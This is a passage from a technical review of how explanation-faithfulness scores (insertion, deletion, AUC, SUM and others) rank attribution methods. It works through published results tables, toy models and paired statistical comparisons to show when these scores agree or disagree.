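| 1, 3, 2 (best ADD) | 0, 9.55, 7.53, 0.92 | 5.85 | 5.11 |
| 1, 2, 3 (best ADD − DEL) | 0, 9.55, 3.67, 0.92 | 4.56 | 2.97 |

The contribution plot puts the broken sensor first, yet it gets the lowest ADD of all six rankings. The ranking with the best ADD puts sensor 1 first, because a reading of 6 next to two zeros departs further from the expected proportion than the real fault does. The ranking with the best ADD − DEL puts the broken sensor last. The detector does react this way to the mixtures, but none of those reactions caused the alarm.

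### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law describes the general worry that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that monetary measures became unreliable once central banks adopted them as targets. Strathern's 1997 wording of the law is the best known.

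*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how a score for explanations could stop tracking their quality. Suppose researchers test a score on existing explainers and find that it tracks quality well. If developers then build new explainers to raise the score, the relation may not hold for the new ones, because the explainers tested no longer represent those in use. Similarly, any evidence that ADD tracks faithfulness among methods such as IG and LIME may not extend to EQO.

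The damage this does can vary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it harms the real goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are not too rare. Their setting is more general than explanations, but the distinction applies here too. Some rankings of 50,000 pixels evidently have excellent scores and almost no connection to the original prediction, and a strong optimiser finds them. Zhou and Shah's beam search found nothing comparable among rankings of 19 words.

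Optimising a score isn't cheating in itself. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* points out that benchmarks are meant to inspire such efforts, and that lowering error on ImageNet produced real advances in computer vision. By that standard, a score is a good benchmark only if the methods that raise it also get better at the real task. Insertion alone fails this test for unrestricted pixel masks.

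A high ADD score still shows that restoring these features in this order, with this replacement, brings the output back quickly. How surprising that is depends on how the explanation was produced. LIME fits a linear model and could have scored badly, so its 0.649 on the film reviews is some evidence that the linear model captured something. The searched explanation's 0.720 mainly shows that the search worked, but it also gives a lower bound on the best possible score. The best possible score is therefore at least 0.071 above LIME's, which no one could have known from LIME's score alone.

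Zhou and Shah argue that any explainer can be turned into a score that measures how close other attributions come to its own. That explainer will always rank first on the score, so choosing a score means choosing a definition of a good explanation. Tests with a planted cause avoid this problem because the explainer has no access to the answer. Zhou and Shah also recommend measuring whether an explanation helps someone with a task, such as finding a spurious correlation before a model is deployed.

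## Do the scores agree on which explainer is best?

The scores often rank different explainers first, as they did in the experiments that introduced the names AUC, SUM, ADD and DEL. Larger studies find that some scores are closely correlated, while others are uncorrelated or even negatively correlated.

### The results tables for ABIGX

Zhuo and colleagues scored explainers on three models: an autoencoder that detects faults in the Tennessee Eastman Process, a neural network that classifies those faults, and a convolutional network that classifies defects on wafer maps. They included two variants of ABIGX. ABIGX-OneVar repairs one variable at a time and, for a PCA detector, gives exactly the reconstruction-based contributions described earlier. ABIGX-AdvAFR finds the repaired record with an ordinary adversarial attack on the classifier's confidence instead of lowering the classifier's version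 of the SPE.

| Model | Explainer | ADD | DEL | AUC | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant detector | ABIGX | **0.922** | **0.256** | 0.382 | 0.041 |
| | ABIGX-OneVar | 0.903 | 0.275 | **0.478** | **0.055** |
| | Contribution plot | 0.896 | 0.283 | 0.326 | 0.028 |
| | Saliency map | 0.897 | 0.292 | 0.470 | 0.051 |
| | IG | 0.913 | 0.267 | 0.395 | 0.045 |
| Plant classifier | ABIGX | **0.890** | **0.032** | 0.557 | **0.075** |
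| | ABIGX-OneVar | 0.723 | 0.121 | 0.584 | 0.073 |
| | ABIGX-AdvAFR | 0.726 | 0.135 | **0.608** | 0.074 |
| | Saliency map | 0.732 | 0.133 | 0.573 | 0.072 |
| | DeepLift | 0.876 | 0.042 | 0.400 | 0.037 |
| | IG | 0.886 | 0.043 | 0.415 | 0.045 |
| Wafer classifier | ABIGX | **0.859** | **0.040** | **0.839** | 0.524 |
| | Saliency map | 0.623 | 0.236 | 0.571 | 0.298 |
| | IG | 0.796 | 0.052 | 0.814 | 0.477 |
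| | DeepLift | 0.806 | 0.053 | 0.812 | **0.541** |

ABIGX ranks first in all six comparisons on ADD and DEL, but in only two of the six on AUC and SUM. On the plant detector, it ranks fourth out of five on both AUC and SUM.

The table also gives the rank correlation between each pair of scores (1 for the same order of explainers, −1 for the reverse), with DEL counted as better when lower:

| Pair of scores | Plant detector | Plant classifier | Wafer classifier |
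|---|---|---|---|
| AUC and SUM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| ADD and DEL | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| AUC and ADD | 0.10 | −0.71 | 0.80 |
| AUC and DEL | −0.20 | −0.77 | 1.00 |

These figures are rough, since each model has only four to six explainers. On the wafers, most of the scores roughly agree, and the saliency map comes last on all four. On the plant classifier, the AUC ranking is nearly the reverse of the ADD and DEL rankings. IG and DeepLift do well at predicting what the model will do and badly at finding the labelled cause, while the saliency map and the two ABIGX variants do the opposite. ABIGX is the only explainer there that does fairly well on both, which is probably the paper's best argument for it.

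Zhuo and colleagues suggest that explanations which account for interactions between variables are closer to how the model handles a record. That may explain part of ABIGX's lead on ADD and DEL. The split may also arise because IG multiplies gradients by each variable's distance from the normal sample, so a sensor downstream of the fault gets a large attribution if its reading has moved far. Restoring the sensor's normal reading changes the output, so the large attribution improves IG's ADD and DEL scores. It worsens IG's AUC and SUM scores because the sensor isn't part of the labelled cause.

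### How far are these values from chance?

All five AUC values for the plant detector are below 0.5, the score expected from a random ranking. ABIGX-OneVar's explanations are the closest of the five to the true root variables, as Zhuo and colleagues say, but their AUC of 0.478 means that a known-cause variable outranks another variable slightly less than half the time. Reversing the contribution plot's ranking would give an AUC of 1 − 0.326 = 0.674, higher than any of the five.

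The SUM values show a similar pattern. With 33 variables, a uniform attribution has a SUM of 0.03, 0.06 or 0.09 when the known cause contains one, two or three variables. The detector's explainers score between 0.028 and 0.055, and the classifier's between 0.037 and 0.075. If the known causes contain two variables on average, a uniform attribution would beat every explainer of the detector.

The tables have no error bars, but a rough calculation shows how large they might be. For a fault with two causes, the AUC of one random ranking has a standard deviation of 0.21. Records of the same fault probably get similar attributions, so suppose that the average over 14 faults varies about as much as the average of 14 independent rankings. Its standard deviation is then about 0.06. Every AUC for the plant classifier lies within two standard deviations of 0.5. For the detector, only the contribution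 plot's AUC is clearly outside that range, and it is below 0.5, which is worse than random.

ABIGX looks better in the paper's plots than in these averages. In the plot of the detector's explanations for Fault 14, for example, ABIGX gives its highest contributions to the three root variables. If that amounts to an AUC of 1 on Fault 14, and every fault counts equally, the other 13 faults must average only 0.33, because the overall AUC is 0.382.

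On ADD and DEL, however, every explainer does better than a random ranking. Hama and colleagues proved that a random ranking has an expected ADD − DEL of zero. Here the difference is at least 0.60 for every explainer of the detector and at least 0.59 for every explainer of the plant classifier. So the explainers find variables that change the models' outputs, but, at least on the detector, they don't find the labelled causes any more often than a random ranking would. The simplest explanation is that the detector reacts mostly to variables that the label leaves out, such as sensors downstream of the fault. In that case the low AUC values aren't evidence against the explainers, but they also can't show that one explainer is more correct than another.

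Only the ADD and DEL results still support the paper's claim of "general superiority". The margins on the plant data are small: ABIGX beats IG by 0.009 on ADD and 0.011 on DEL for the detector, and by 0.004 and 0.011 for the classifier. Without error bars, it is hard to know whether these margins would hold with a different normal sample or a retrained network. ABIGX's lead on all three models is more convincing than any single margin, although the two plant models share their data. The wafer result is the strongest, with a lead of 0.053 on ADD over the runner-up, DeepLift.

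The wafer AUC of 0.839 is also well above 0.5. The wafer SUM is harder to judge because its chance level depends on how much of each wafer the circles cover, which the paper doesn't report. The saliency map gets a SUM of 0.298 with an AUC of only 0.571, so the circles may well cover a sizeable part of the wafer.

The variant ABIGX-AdvAFR omits the classifier's version of the SPE to test whether that component helps. It clearly does on ADD and DEL, but on AUC the variant scores 0.051 higher, about one standard deviation by the calculation above. Someone relying on AUC alone would therefore have removed the component, despite its benefit on ADD and DEL.

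### When insertion and deletion disagree

ADD and DEL mostly agree in these tables, but insertion and deletion can give opposite results on photographs. In Zhang and McMillan's comparison on VGG16, IG has the best deletion area (0.039) and the worst insertion area (0.098). EQO, as described earlier, does the reverse. A paper that reported only one of the two tests could rank either explainer first, depending on which test it chose.

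IG's maps tend to be grainy, with high values scattered over many pixels, and this alone could produce the split. Convolutional networks build their predictions from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Removing scattered pixels damages many neighbourhoods, so the output collapses early and the deletion area is small. The insertion area is small too, because restoring the same pixels to a blank image completes hardly any neighbourhoods until late in the test.

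A toy model isolates the effect. Take a picture with four patches of four pixels each, and let the output be the fraction of patches that are complete. All 16 pixels are equally important, so no ranking contains more information about the model than another. Two rankings nevertheless get very different scores:

| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
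| One pixel from each patch in turn | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| One whole patch after another | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0 |

The scattered ranking scores better on deletion and worse on insertion, both because of how the pixels are arranged. Here, subtracting one area from the other removes the effect completely.

On VGG16, the same subtraction gives 0.059 for IG and 0.351 for Grad-CAM, so IG's first place on deletion is weak evidence that it found the important pixels. IG may still explain VGG16 well, because a faithful map would also be grainy if the network depends on a few isolated pixels in each neighbourhood. But a random scatter of pixels can also do well on deletion, as it did against Grad-CAM in the tests by Nieradzik and colleagues.

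### Which scores agree in larger studies?

Researchers have known for some time that scores for explanations disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) cites two earlier examples. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, and found that scores for saliency maps don't measure the same notion of fidelity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) concluded that some fidelity scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

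A much larger comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), gave more favourable results. It applied 13 explainers to four models that process documents such as letters, forms and receipts. The models classified documents, labelled individual words or answered questions across eight data sets. *DocXEval* computed 17 scores for each explainer and measured the rank correlation between scores.

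Five of the faithfulness scores agreed strongly:

- AOPC, the relative of DEL.
- The area between the curves for removing the most and the least important features first, which is ADD − DEL if the replacement values match.
- Sufficiency, the relative of ADD.
- Faithfulness estimation, another score that removes features in order of attribution.
- Faithfulness correlation, which removes random groups of features and correlates the fall in output with the groups' total attribution.

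A sixth, sensitivity-n, had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with the others. Infidelity and monotonicity had none.

Saifullah and colleagues judge those last two scores, monotonicity and infidelity, unsuitable for this setting. Monotonicity is 1 if the output curve moves in one direction throughout and 0 otherwise. Even slight noise breaks the pattern, so nearly every explanation got 0. The version of infidelity that adds noise to the inputs gave nearly the same value to every explainer except the two based on attention weights.

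One likely reason scores like ADD and DEL agreed here, after disagreeing sharply on VGG16, is that Saifullah and colleagues added up each explainer's attributions over whole words and 16 × 16 blocks of pixels before scoring them. Scattering single pixels therefore couldn't raise or lower an explainer's score. They also tested replacement values on random features and chose the ones that disturbed the model least, which should reduce the number of out-of-distribution inputs. Some of the agreement also comes from how the scores are defined, because AOPC and the area between the curves both use the curve for removing the most important features first.

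Agreement between the scores also doesn't rule out a shared bias. The explainers that need a baseline used the same replacement values and feature groups as the scores. Occlusion, which here removes the contents of a sliding window, is itself close to a small removal test. It had the best average rank on faithfulness. That could be because it is the most faithful explainer, or because several scores are biased towards it by the replacement values they share with it.

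Saifullah and colleagues also tested whether the differences between explainers were statistically significant. They ranked the explainers for each combination of data set and model, then compared every pair. Many pairs with quite different average ranks did not differ significantly. On completeness, for example, KernelSHAP ranked above IG, but the difference wasn't significant.

Explainers that do well on the same scores can still contradict each other. The three best overall were occlusion, IG and raw attention, which uses a transformer's attention weights as attributions. On a collection of scanned documents, raw attention placed up to 80% of the most important features in the page image, while IG assigned most of the importance to the text. An engineer deciding whether the model still needed the image would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two they used.

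### Testing the scores on damaged explanations

A correlation between two scores can't show which of them is right. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) therefore damage explanations on purpose, so that they know which of two explanations is better before scoring them.

They also propose a new score, based on the idea that a good explanation should contain enough information to reconstruct the model's predictions. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, which gives the feature's effect at each of its values. To predict a new case, they read each feature's effect off its curve and add the effects up, fitting only the overall level. The score is $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in the model's predictions that the rebuilt predictions reproduce on unseen data. SHAP reached 0.80 on average and LIME 0.54.

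The damage test used 13 real data sets and four kinds of model. Selbæk and Hammer added increasing amounts of noise to the curves. In the most severe version, they instead shuffled each curve's values, which kept the effect sizes but assigned them to the wrong feature values. The table shows how often the intact explanation did better on each score, where chance is 0.5. The last column shows the average rank correlation with $R^2$ when the scores are used to rank four undamaged explainers.

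| Score | Mild noise | Shuffled curve | Average of four tests | Correlation with $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.45 |
| Rebuilt predictions ($R^2$) | 0.932 | 0.995 | 0.967 | – |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.958 | 0.04 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.347 | 0.738 | 0.43 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.346 | 0.01 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.324 | 0.00 |

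Infidelity works well under heavy noise but usually gives the shuffled explanation a better score than the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to infidelity mostly testing the sizes of the effects, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity give damaged explanations better scores throughout, because they measure how concentrated an attribution is, and noise tends to inflate a few features at random. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but a benchmark that averages them with faithfulness scores could reward an explainer for attributions that are concentrated but wrong.

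Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It detects damage almost as reliably as the best scores, presumably because noise makes the curves jagged. But its ranking of undamaged explainers is almost unrelated to the ranking by $R^2$. Two scores can therefore both detect damage reliably and still rank different explainers first.

Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their test is somewhat circular, because it damages curves and their own score is built from curves. Damaging the raw attributions instead might put the scores in a different order. Even so, it is hard to excuse a score that rates a shuffled explanation above the original.

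The experiment didn't include insertion and deletion. They use only the ranking of the features, so they could miss an error like LIME's, whose attributions are too small because its local models shrink their coefficients. Rescaling LIME's curves to fit the model raises its $R^2$ from 0.54 to 0.76.

The best explainer under the same score can also change with the data. On the real data, SHAP's $R^2$ was 0.096 higher than that of partial dependence plots, which show the model's average prediction as one feature varies. On five artificial data sets with independent features, SHAP's $R^2$ was 0.005 lower. Selbæk and Hammer had proved that adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model when features are independent, so SHAP could at most have tied. Plant sensors are usually strongly correlated, so a ranking from data with independent features may not apply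 to them.

### Faulty measures or different questions?

The scores may disagree because faithfulness is a single property that some of them measure badly. This fits the results for monotonicity on documents and infidelity on shuffled curves. If so, the remedy would be to discard the bad scores and wait for the rest to converge.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement has a different cause. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but an attribution has no single fixed meaning. It can be read as a forecast of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of a few important ones. Each reading can be true or false independently of the others, so scores that test different readings will disagree even if they all work perfectly.

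They call two scores rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the scores rank two explanations in opposite orders. To prove that three common scores have this property, they construct a model with four inputs, each on or off. With all four on, the output is 20, and switching off input 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two inputs on, the output is 1 for inputs 1 and 2, 5 for 1 and 4, 7 for 2 and 3, and 6 for 3 and 4. With fewer than two on, it is 0.

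The table gives their scores for three attributions. The ADD and DEL columns are additions, calculated from the same model with its outputs divided by 20.

| Attribution | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) | ADD (high) | DEL (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 | 0.38 | **0.30** |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 | **0.45** | 0.40 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** | 0.41 | 0.36 |

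A different attribution scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and ADD ranks the three attributions in the reverse order of DEL. Comprehensiveness and DEL also disagree, although both remove the top features, because comprehensiveness removes the top two together, while DEL also includes the first step, where removing input 1 takes away 12 of the 20 points. Measurement error can't explain these disagreements, because the model has no noise and no training data that an input could differ from.

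The proof shows only that the scores can disagree. It relies on a specially built model with strong interactions, and the strong correlations in *DocXEval* suggest that such reversals may be uncommon in some settings.

To locate the differences between scores, Shanklin and colleagues describe each score in three parts: the altered inputs it compares with the original (comparisons), what it counts as a good response from the model (assessment), and how it combines the results (aggregation). Their list includes insertion, and deletion fits the same pattern:

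| Score | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | top features restored, at every size | high output | mean |
| DEL | top features removed, at every size | low output | mean |
| Comprehensiveness | selected features removed, at one size | large fall in output | none needed |
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | small squared error in the predicted fall | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random groups of features replaced | fall in output, paired with the group's total attribution | correlation |

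AUC and SUM don't fit this description because it requires the assessment to use the model's output, and neither score runs the model. So the disagreement between AUC and ADD in the plant tables isn't about how to measure faithfulness. Zhang and McMillan's test, which switches off parts of the network, doesn't fit the description either. Shanklin and colleagues would regard requiring the explanation to follow the model's internal computation as a rival concept of faithfulness, rather than another way to complete the same one.

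Part of their case against blaming the disagreement on faulty measures is weak. They argue that because their scheme reproduces each existing score's ranking exactly, the scores differ in what they define and not in how well they measure it. But a badly designed score also defines something exactly. Infidelity fits the scheme, yet it rated the shuffled explanation better about two times in three in Selbæk and Hammer's test. The scheme makes the choices behind a score visible, but showing that they are bad choices takes a test or an argument about the score's purpose.

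Both explanations are probably right, but they apply to different scores. The monotonicity score did not work on documents. ADD and DEL disagree in the four-input model because they measure different things, so measuring more carefully wouldn't make them agree.

For scores of the second kind, Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing by the purpose of the explanation. Their case study is consumer credit in the United States, where a lender that refuses a loan must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by a form of Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Past missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names missed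 payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit history alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons.

ADD and DEL come down on different sides here. With outputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores are:

| Ranking | ADD | DEL |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries, credit history, credit use | **0.49** | 0.40 |
| Credit history, missed payments, inquiries, credit use | 0.35 | **0.34** |

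The ranking with the better DEL score is more useful to an applicant looking for the one error most worth correcting. But the effect of correcting one factor isn't a reliable guide in general. If either of two factors were enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one would change nothing, so a notice based on that effect might omit both.

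## How should two explainers be compared with these scores?

Whether a test shows any difference between explainers can depend on how it is set up. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant), then tested seven explainers on 116 new scans. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and its attention weights set how much each patch draws on the others. Two of the explainers use those weights, two use gradients, and three (Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout) combine both.

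They ran the deletion test in steps of 5% with four ways of removing a patch. Black and white masking overwrite it with values far outside the range of the real scans. Minimum-intensity masking uses the darkest value in the scan. Attention masking needs no replacement value, because it stops the network from attending to the patch. A random ranking served as the control, and every score has a 95% interval:

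| Removal | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 (0.348–0.363) | 0.347 (0.338–0.356) | 0.346 (0.340–0.353) |
| White | 0.409 (0.383–0.435) | 0.332 (0.314–0.350) | 0.342 (0.327–0.357) |
| Minimum intensity | 0.476 (0.438–0.514) | 0.323 (0.304–0.342) | 0.327 (0.311–0.342) |
| Attention masking | 0.512 (0.479–0.546) | 0.336 (0.314–0.358) | 0.336 (0.318–0.355) |

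With black masking, Grad-CAM is only 0.008 better than a random ranking, and the intervals overlap. With attention masking, it is 0.176 better. An evaluation that used only black masking would have shown almost no difference between the explainers. Without the random ranking, readers could not have told whether the explainers were all good or all useless.

If the network gives every badly damaged scan the same three probabilities, its confidence averaged over the three classes is 1/3, because the probabilities add up to 1. The value of 0.355 is close to this, and with black masking all the class-specific explainers and the random ranking score between 0.346 and 0.358. The output probably collapsed to nearly fixed probabilities within the first few steps, leaving little for the ranking to affect. Poolpol and colleagues blame out-of-distribution inputs and prefer attention masking, though white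 and minimum-intensity masking also separate the two best explainers from chance.

### Does the explainer know the class?

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout explain one chosen class. Plain Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, and Last-layer Attention give the same map for every class. Deletion tracks the model's confidence in one class, so it favours explainers that take that class into account.

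To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient-based explainers by averaging their maps over the three classes. These are deletion scores with attention masking:

| Explainer | Class-specific | Class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
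| Last-layer Attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention Rollout | – | 0.413 |

Ordinary Grad-CAM beats Last-layer Attention by 0.071, but its class-agnostic version loses to it by 0.068. Part of Grad-CAM's lead therefore seems to come from using class information. It's hard to say how much, because the class-agnostic versions also use absolute gradients where the originals discard negative contributions, which could explain some of the drop.

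The class-specific scores are still better for understanding why the network called a scan malignant, since information about the class is a real advantage for that purpose. The class-agnostic scores are more useful for comparing how well gradients and attention weights locate evidence. In a plant, the issue arises for fault classifiers but not for a detector, which has only one output.

### How much of the curve counts?

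Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tie at 0.336 over the whole deletion curve. Over the first 30% of the curve, Gradient Attention Rollout has the lower (better) score, 0.110 against 0.117. Dividing these partial areas by 0.3 gives the average confidence over that part of the curve, which is 0.37 for Gradient Attention Rollout, 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.58 for the random ranking. The two explainers' intervals overlap, so Gradient Attention Rollout's lead may be due to chance.

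A partial area makes sense when people will look only at the top of the ranking, and it avoids the most heavily damaged inputs, but it ignores the rest of the ranking. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports areas over the first 5% and the first 20% of a deletion curve. Over the first 5%, an explainer for transformers called TIBAV and a version of LRP score about the same, at 8.13 and 8.19 (lower is better). Over the first 20%, the LRP version is clearly better, at 6.97 against 7.60. Because the cut-off can change the comparison, the tester should choose it before seeing the scores, ideally from the number of features a user will read.

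### Settings that can change the winner

**Probability or raw score.** *Playing the Network Backward* tracks raw class scores (logits) because probabilities saturate. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, track probabilities because they are bounded and closer to what the model actually outputs. The choice can reverse a result even in a model with no interactions between its raw contributions. Suppose a two-class model's logit is 9 on the fault record and 0 on the normal sample, where variable 1 contributes 5, variables 2 and 3 contribute 2 each, and variable 4 contributes nothing:

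| Ranking | Logits during DEL | DEL on logits | DEL on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 9, 4, 4, 2, 0 | **3.63** | 0.90 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 9, 7, 5, 0, 0 | 4.13 | **0.81** |

Removing variable 1 first lowers the logit from 9 to 4 but the probability only from 0.9999 to 0.98. The second ranking lowers the logit more slowly at first but brings it to zero one step earlier, and the probability changes most when the logit is near zero. Both outputs are valid, but the test should use the one that the explainers are meant to explain.

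The predicted class is a better choice than the true class for measuring faithfulness. The two differ whenever the model is wrong. The MRI network has an accuracy of 0.57, so they differ for about 50 of the 116 scans. If the network wrongly calls a healthy scan malignant, a faithful explanation highlights whatever looked malignant. Removing that region may raise the network's confidence in the true class, so a test that tracks the true class would penalise the explanation even though it correctly shows what the network relied on.

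Even then, the test does not measure changes in the other classes, so *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) adds a score that counts how many top-ranked pixels the tester must remove before the predicted class changes.

**Step size.** If the output never rises, the trapezoid rule with steps of width $h$ gives an area that is off by at most $h/2$ times the total fall. For an output that falls from 1 to 0, that limit is 0.025 with 5% steps and 0.05 with 10% steps. The errors partly cancel when two explainers are compared, but a lead of 0.01 with 10% steps means little until a run with smaller steps confirms it. When the output drops almost immediately, as it seems to with black masking, most of the difference between explainers may lie within the first step.

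The formula for the area also affects the scores. Møller and colleagues average the points after each insertion and leave out the starting point. This raises Explainer A's ADD in the running example from 0.78 to 0.88, and B's from 0.72 to 0.82. For 33 sensors the shift is about 0.015, which is larger than ABIGX's lead of 0.009 over IG on the plant detector. The shift is the same for every explainer of a given record, so it can't change which one scores better within a study, but it can make a comparison with scores from another paper misleading.

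KernelSHAP had the highest pointing-game score in *Playing the Network Backward*, at 0.961. It gives every pixel in a superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels) the same value, so those pixels tie. The test counted a hit if any pixel in the top patch lay on the object. When the test instead used a single pixel drawn from that patch, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

**Absolute or signed attributions.** *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) introduces FullGrad, an explainer that adds the effect of a network's bias terms to its gradients. One test uses each explainer to choose which pixels to erase to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. FullGrad scores 8.26 with absolute values and 12.93 with signed ones, where higher is better. The saliency map scores 11.92 and IG 10.81, so FullGrad ranks last of the three with absolute values and first with signed ones. Signs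 matter because the task requires erasing only the strokes that count against a 3. The spread is about 20 for each explainer, so both rankings are uncertain.

If every record uses the same steps, the area under the average curve equals the average of the separate areas. Dividing each curve by its starting value before averaging can change which explainer scores better. Suppose two records start with confidences of 0.9 and 0.3. One explainer has DEL areas of 0.30 and 0.20, and another has 0.36 and 0.17. The first has the better plain average (0.25 against 0.265), but the second is better after rescaling (0.48 against 0.50). This happens because rescaling gives more weight to the record with the lower starting confidence.

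An average curve can also mislead about individual records. Hama and colleagues read a deletion area of 0.27 as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before a network stops classifying a picture as an albatross. This is right if the confidence drops in one step, but a steady decline that reaches zero at 54% has the same area. Sudden drops at different points in many records also average out to a smooth slope.

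### Paired differences

Some inputs are harder than others for every explainer. When two explainers score the same inputs, subtracting one score from the other for each input removes much of that variation. Here are invented DEL scores for explainers P and Q on eight fault records:

| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
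| Q | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Q − P | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Separate 95% intervals run from 0.15 to 0.33 for P and from 0.18 to 0.36 for Q, so they overlap almost completely. The interval for the average difference is

$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $m$ is the number of records. The multiplier $t$ is 2.36 for eight records and approaches 1.96 for large samples. With $s_d = 0.02$, the interval runs from 0.013 to 0.047. It excludes zero, so P has the better DEL on records like these.

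Poolpol and colleagues give only a separate interval for each explainer. They also average the limits for each class to get the limits for the three-class average. This makes the intervals for the average up to 1.7 times as wide as they should be, because the errors of different classes partly cancel. Paired differences on the same 116 scans would compare the two leading explainers more precisely over the first 30% of the curve.

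If the differences are far from normally distributed, the tester can use a bootstrap, which draws records with replacement thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages. The tester can also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences.

A statistically significant difference can still be small. In *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025), a paper on outlining foot ulcers in photographs, Attention Rollout averaged −0.069 on insertion minus deletion, against Grad-CAM's −0.116. The paired test gave p = 0.038 with 200 images and p = 0.058 with 50. The average difference was 0.15 standard deviations, so if the differences are roughly normal, Attention Rollout scores higher on about 56% of images. A tester would need about 350 images to detect an effect that small four times out of five. Both averages are also negative. If both tests use the same replacement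 values, a random ranking averages zero, so even Attention Rollout ranked the pixels worse than chance.

The share of inputs on which one explainer scores better than the other is easy to report alongside the interval. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* compares DeepLift with DeepSHAP, a related method that needs more computation because it averages over several reference inputs. DeepSHAP did better on 60–80% of ImageNet photographs for most scores, but DeepLift did better on most handwritten digits, so a user with simple images would have used more computation and got worse scores with DeepSHAP.

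The formula assumes that the records are independent. A thousand time points from one simulated fault are closer to one record than to a thousand, so the tester should average them first or resample whole runs. Explainers that use random sampling also give attributions that vary between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reran KernelSHAP and LIME, changing only the random seed, and the attribution of one feature typically moved by 0.0003 for KernelSHAP and 0.0022 for LIME. The paper takes the median over repeated runs so that each input contributes one value to the paired test.

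Seven explainers give 21 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about one pair in twenty would look significant by chance. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The corrected tests and the intervals over records still describe only one trained model, and another training run could favour a different explainer.

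### A procedure for the four scores

1. State the question. "Why a fault rather than normal operation?" and "why Fault 6 rather than Fault 7?" need different outputs. For the second kind of question, Elisha and colleagues track the difference between the two classes' probabilities as regions disappear.
2. Fix the model, the output, the treatment of signs, the tie rule, the step size and the number of records before looking at any scores. Tune every explainer on separate records and with similar effort.
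3. Add two controls, a random ranking (averaged over many shuffles) and a uniform attribution.
4. Run ADD and DEL with at least two replacement values, such as several normal samples and the sensor averages, and report each result separately.
5. Report AUC and SUM for each fault, with the number of known-cause features $k$ and the total $n$.
6. Give the average paired difference with its interval and the share of records on which each explainer wins. Repeat with retrained models if possible.

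The random control shows how much of a score is due to the explainer. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper on recognising crop diseases from photographs of leaves, two explainers have insertion areas of 0.932 and 0.925, but a random ordering gets 0.902, so the explainers add only 0.030 and 0.023. The control also tests the code, because its ADD and DEL should be nearly equal when both tests use the same replacement. In the MRI study with attention masking, they are 0.505 and 0.512.

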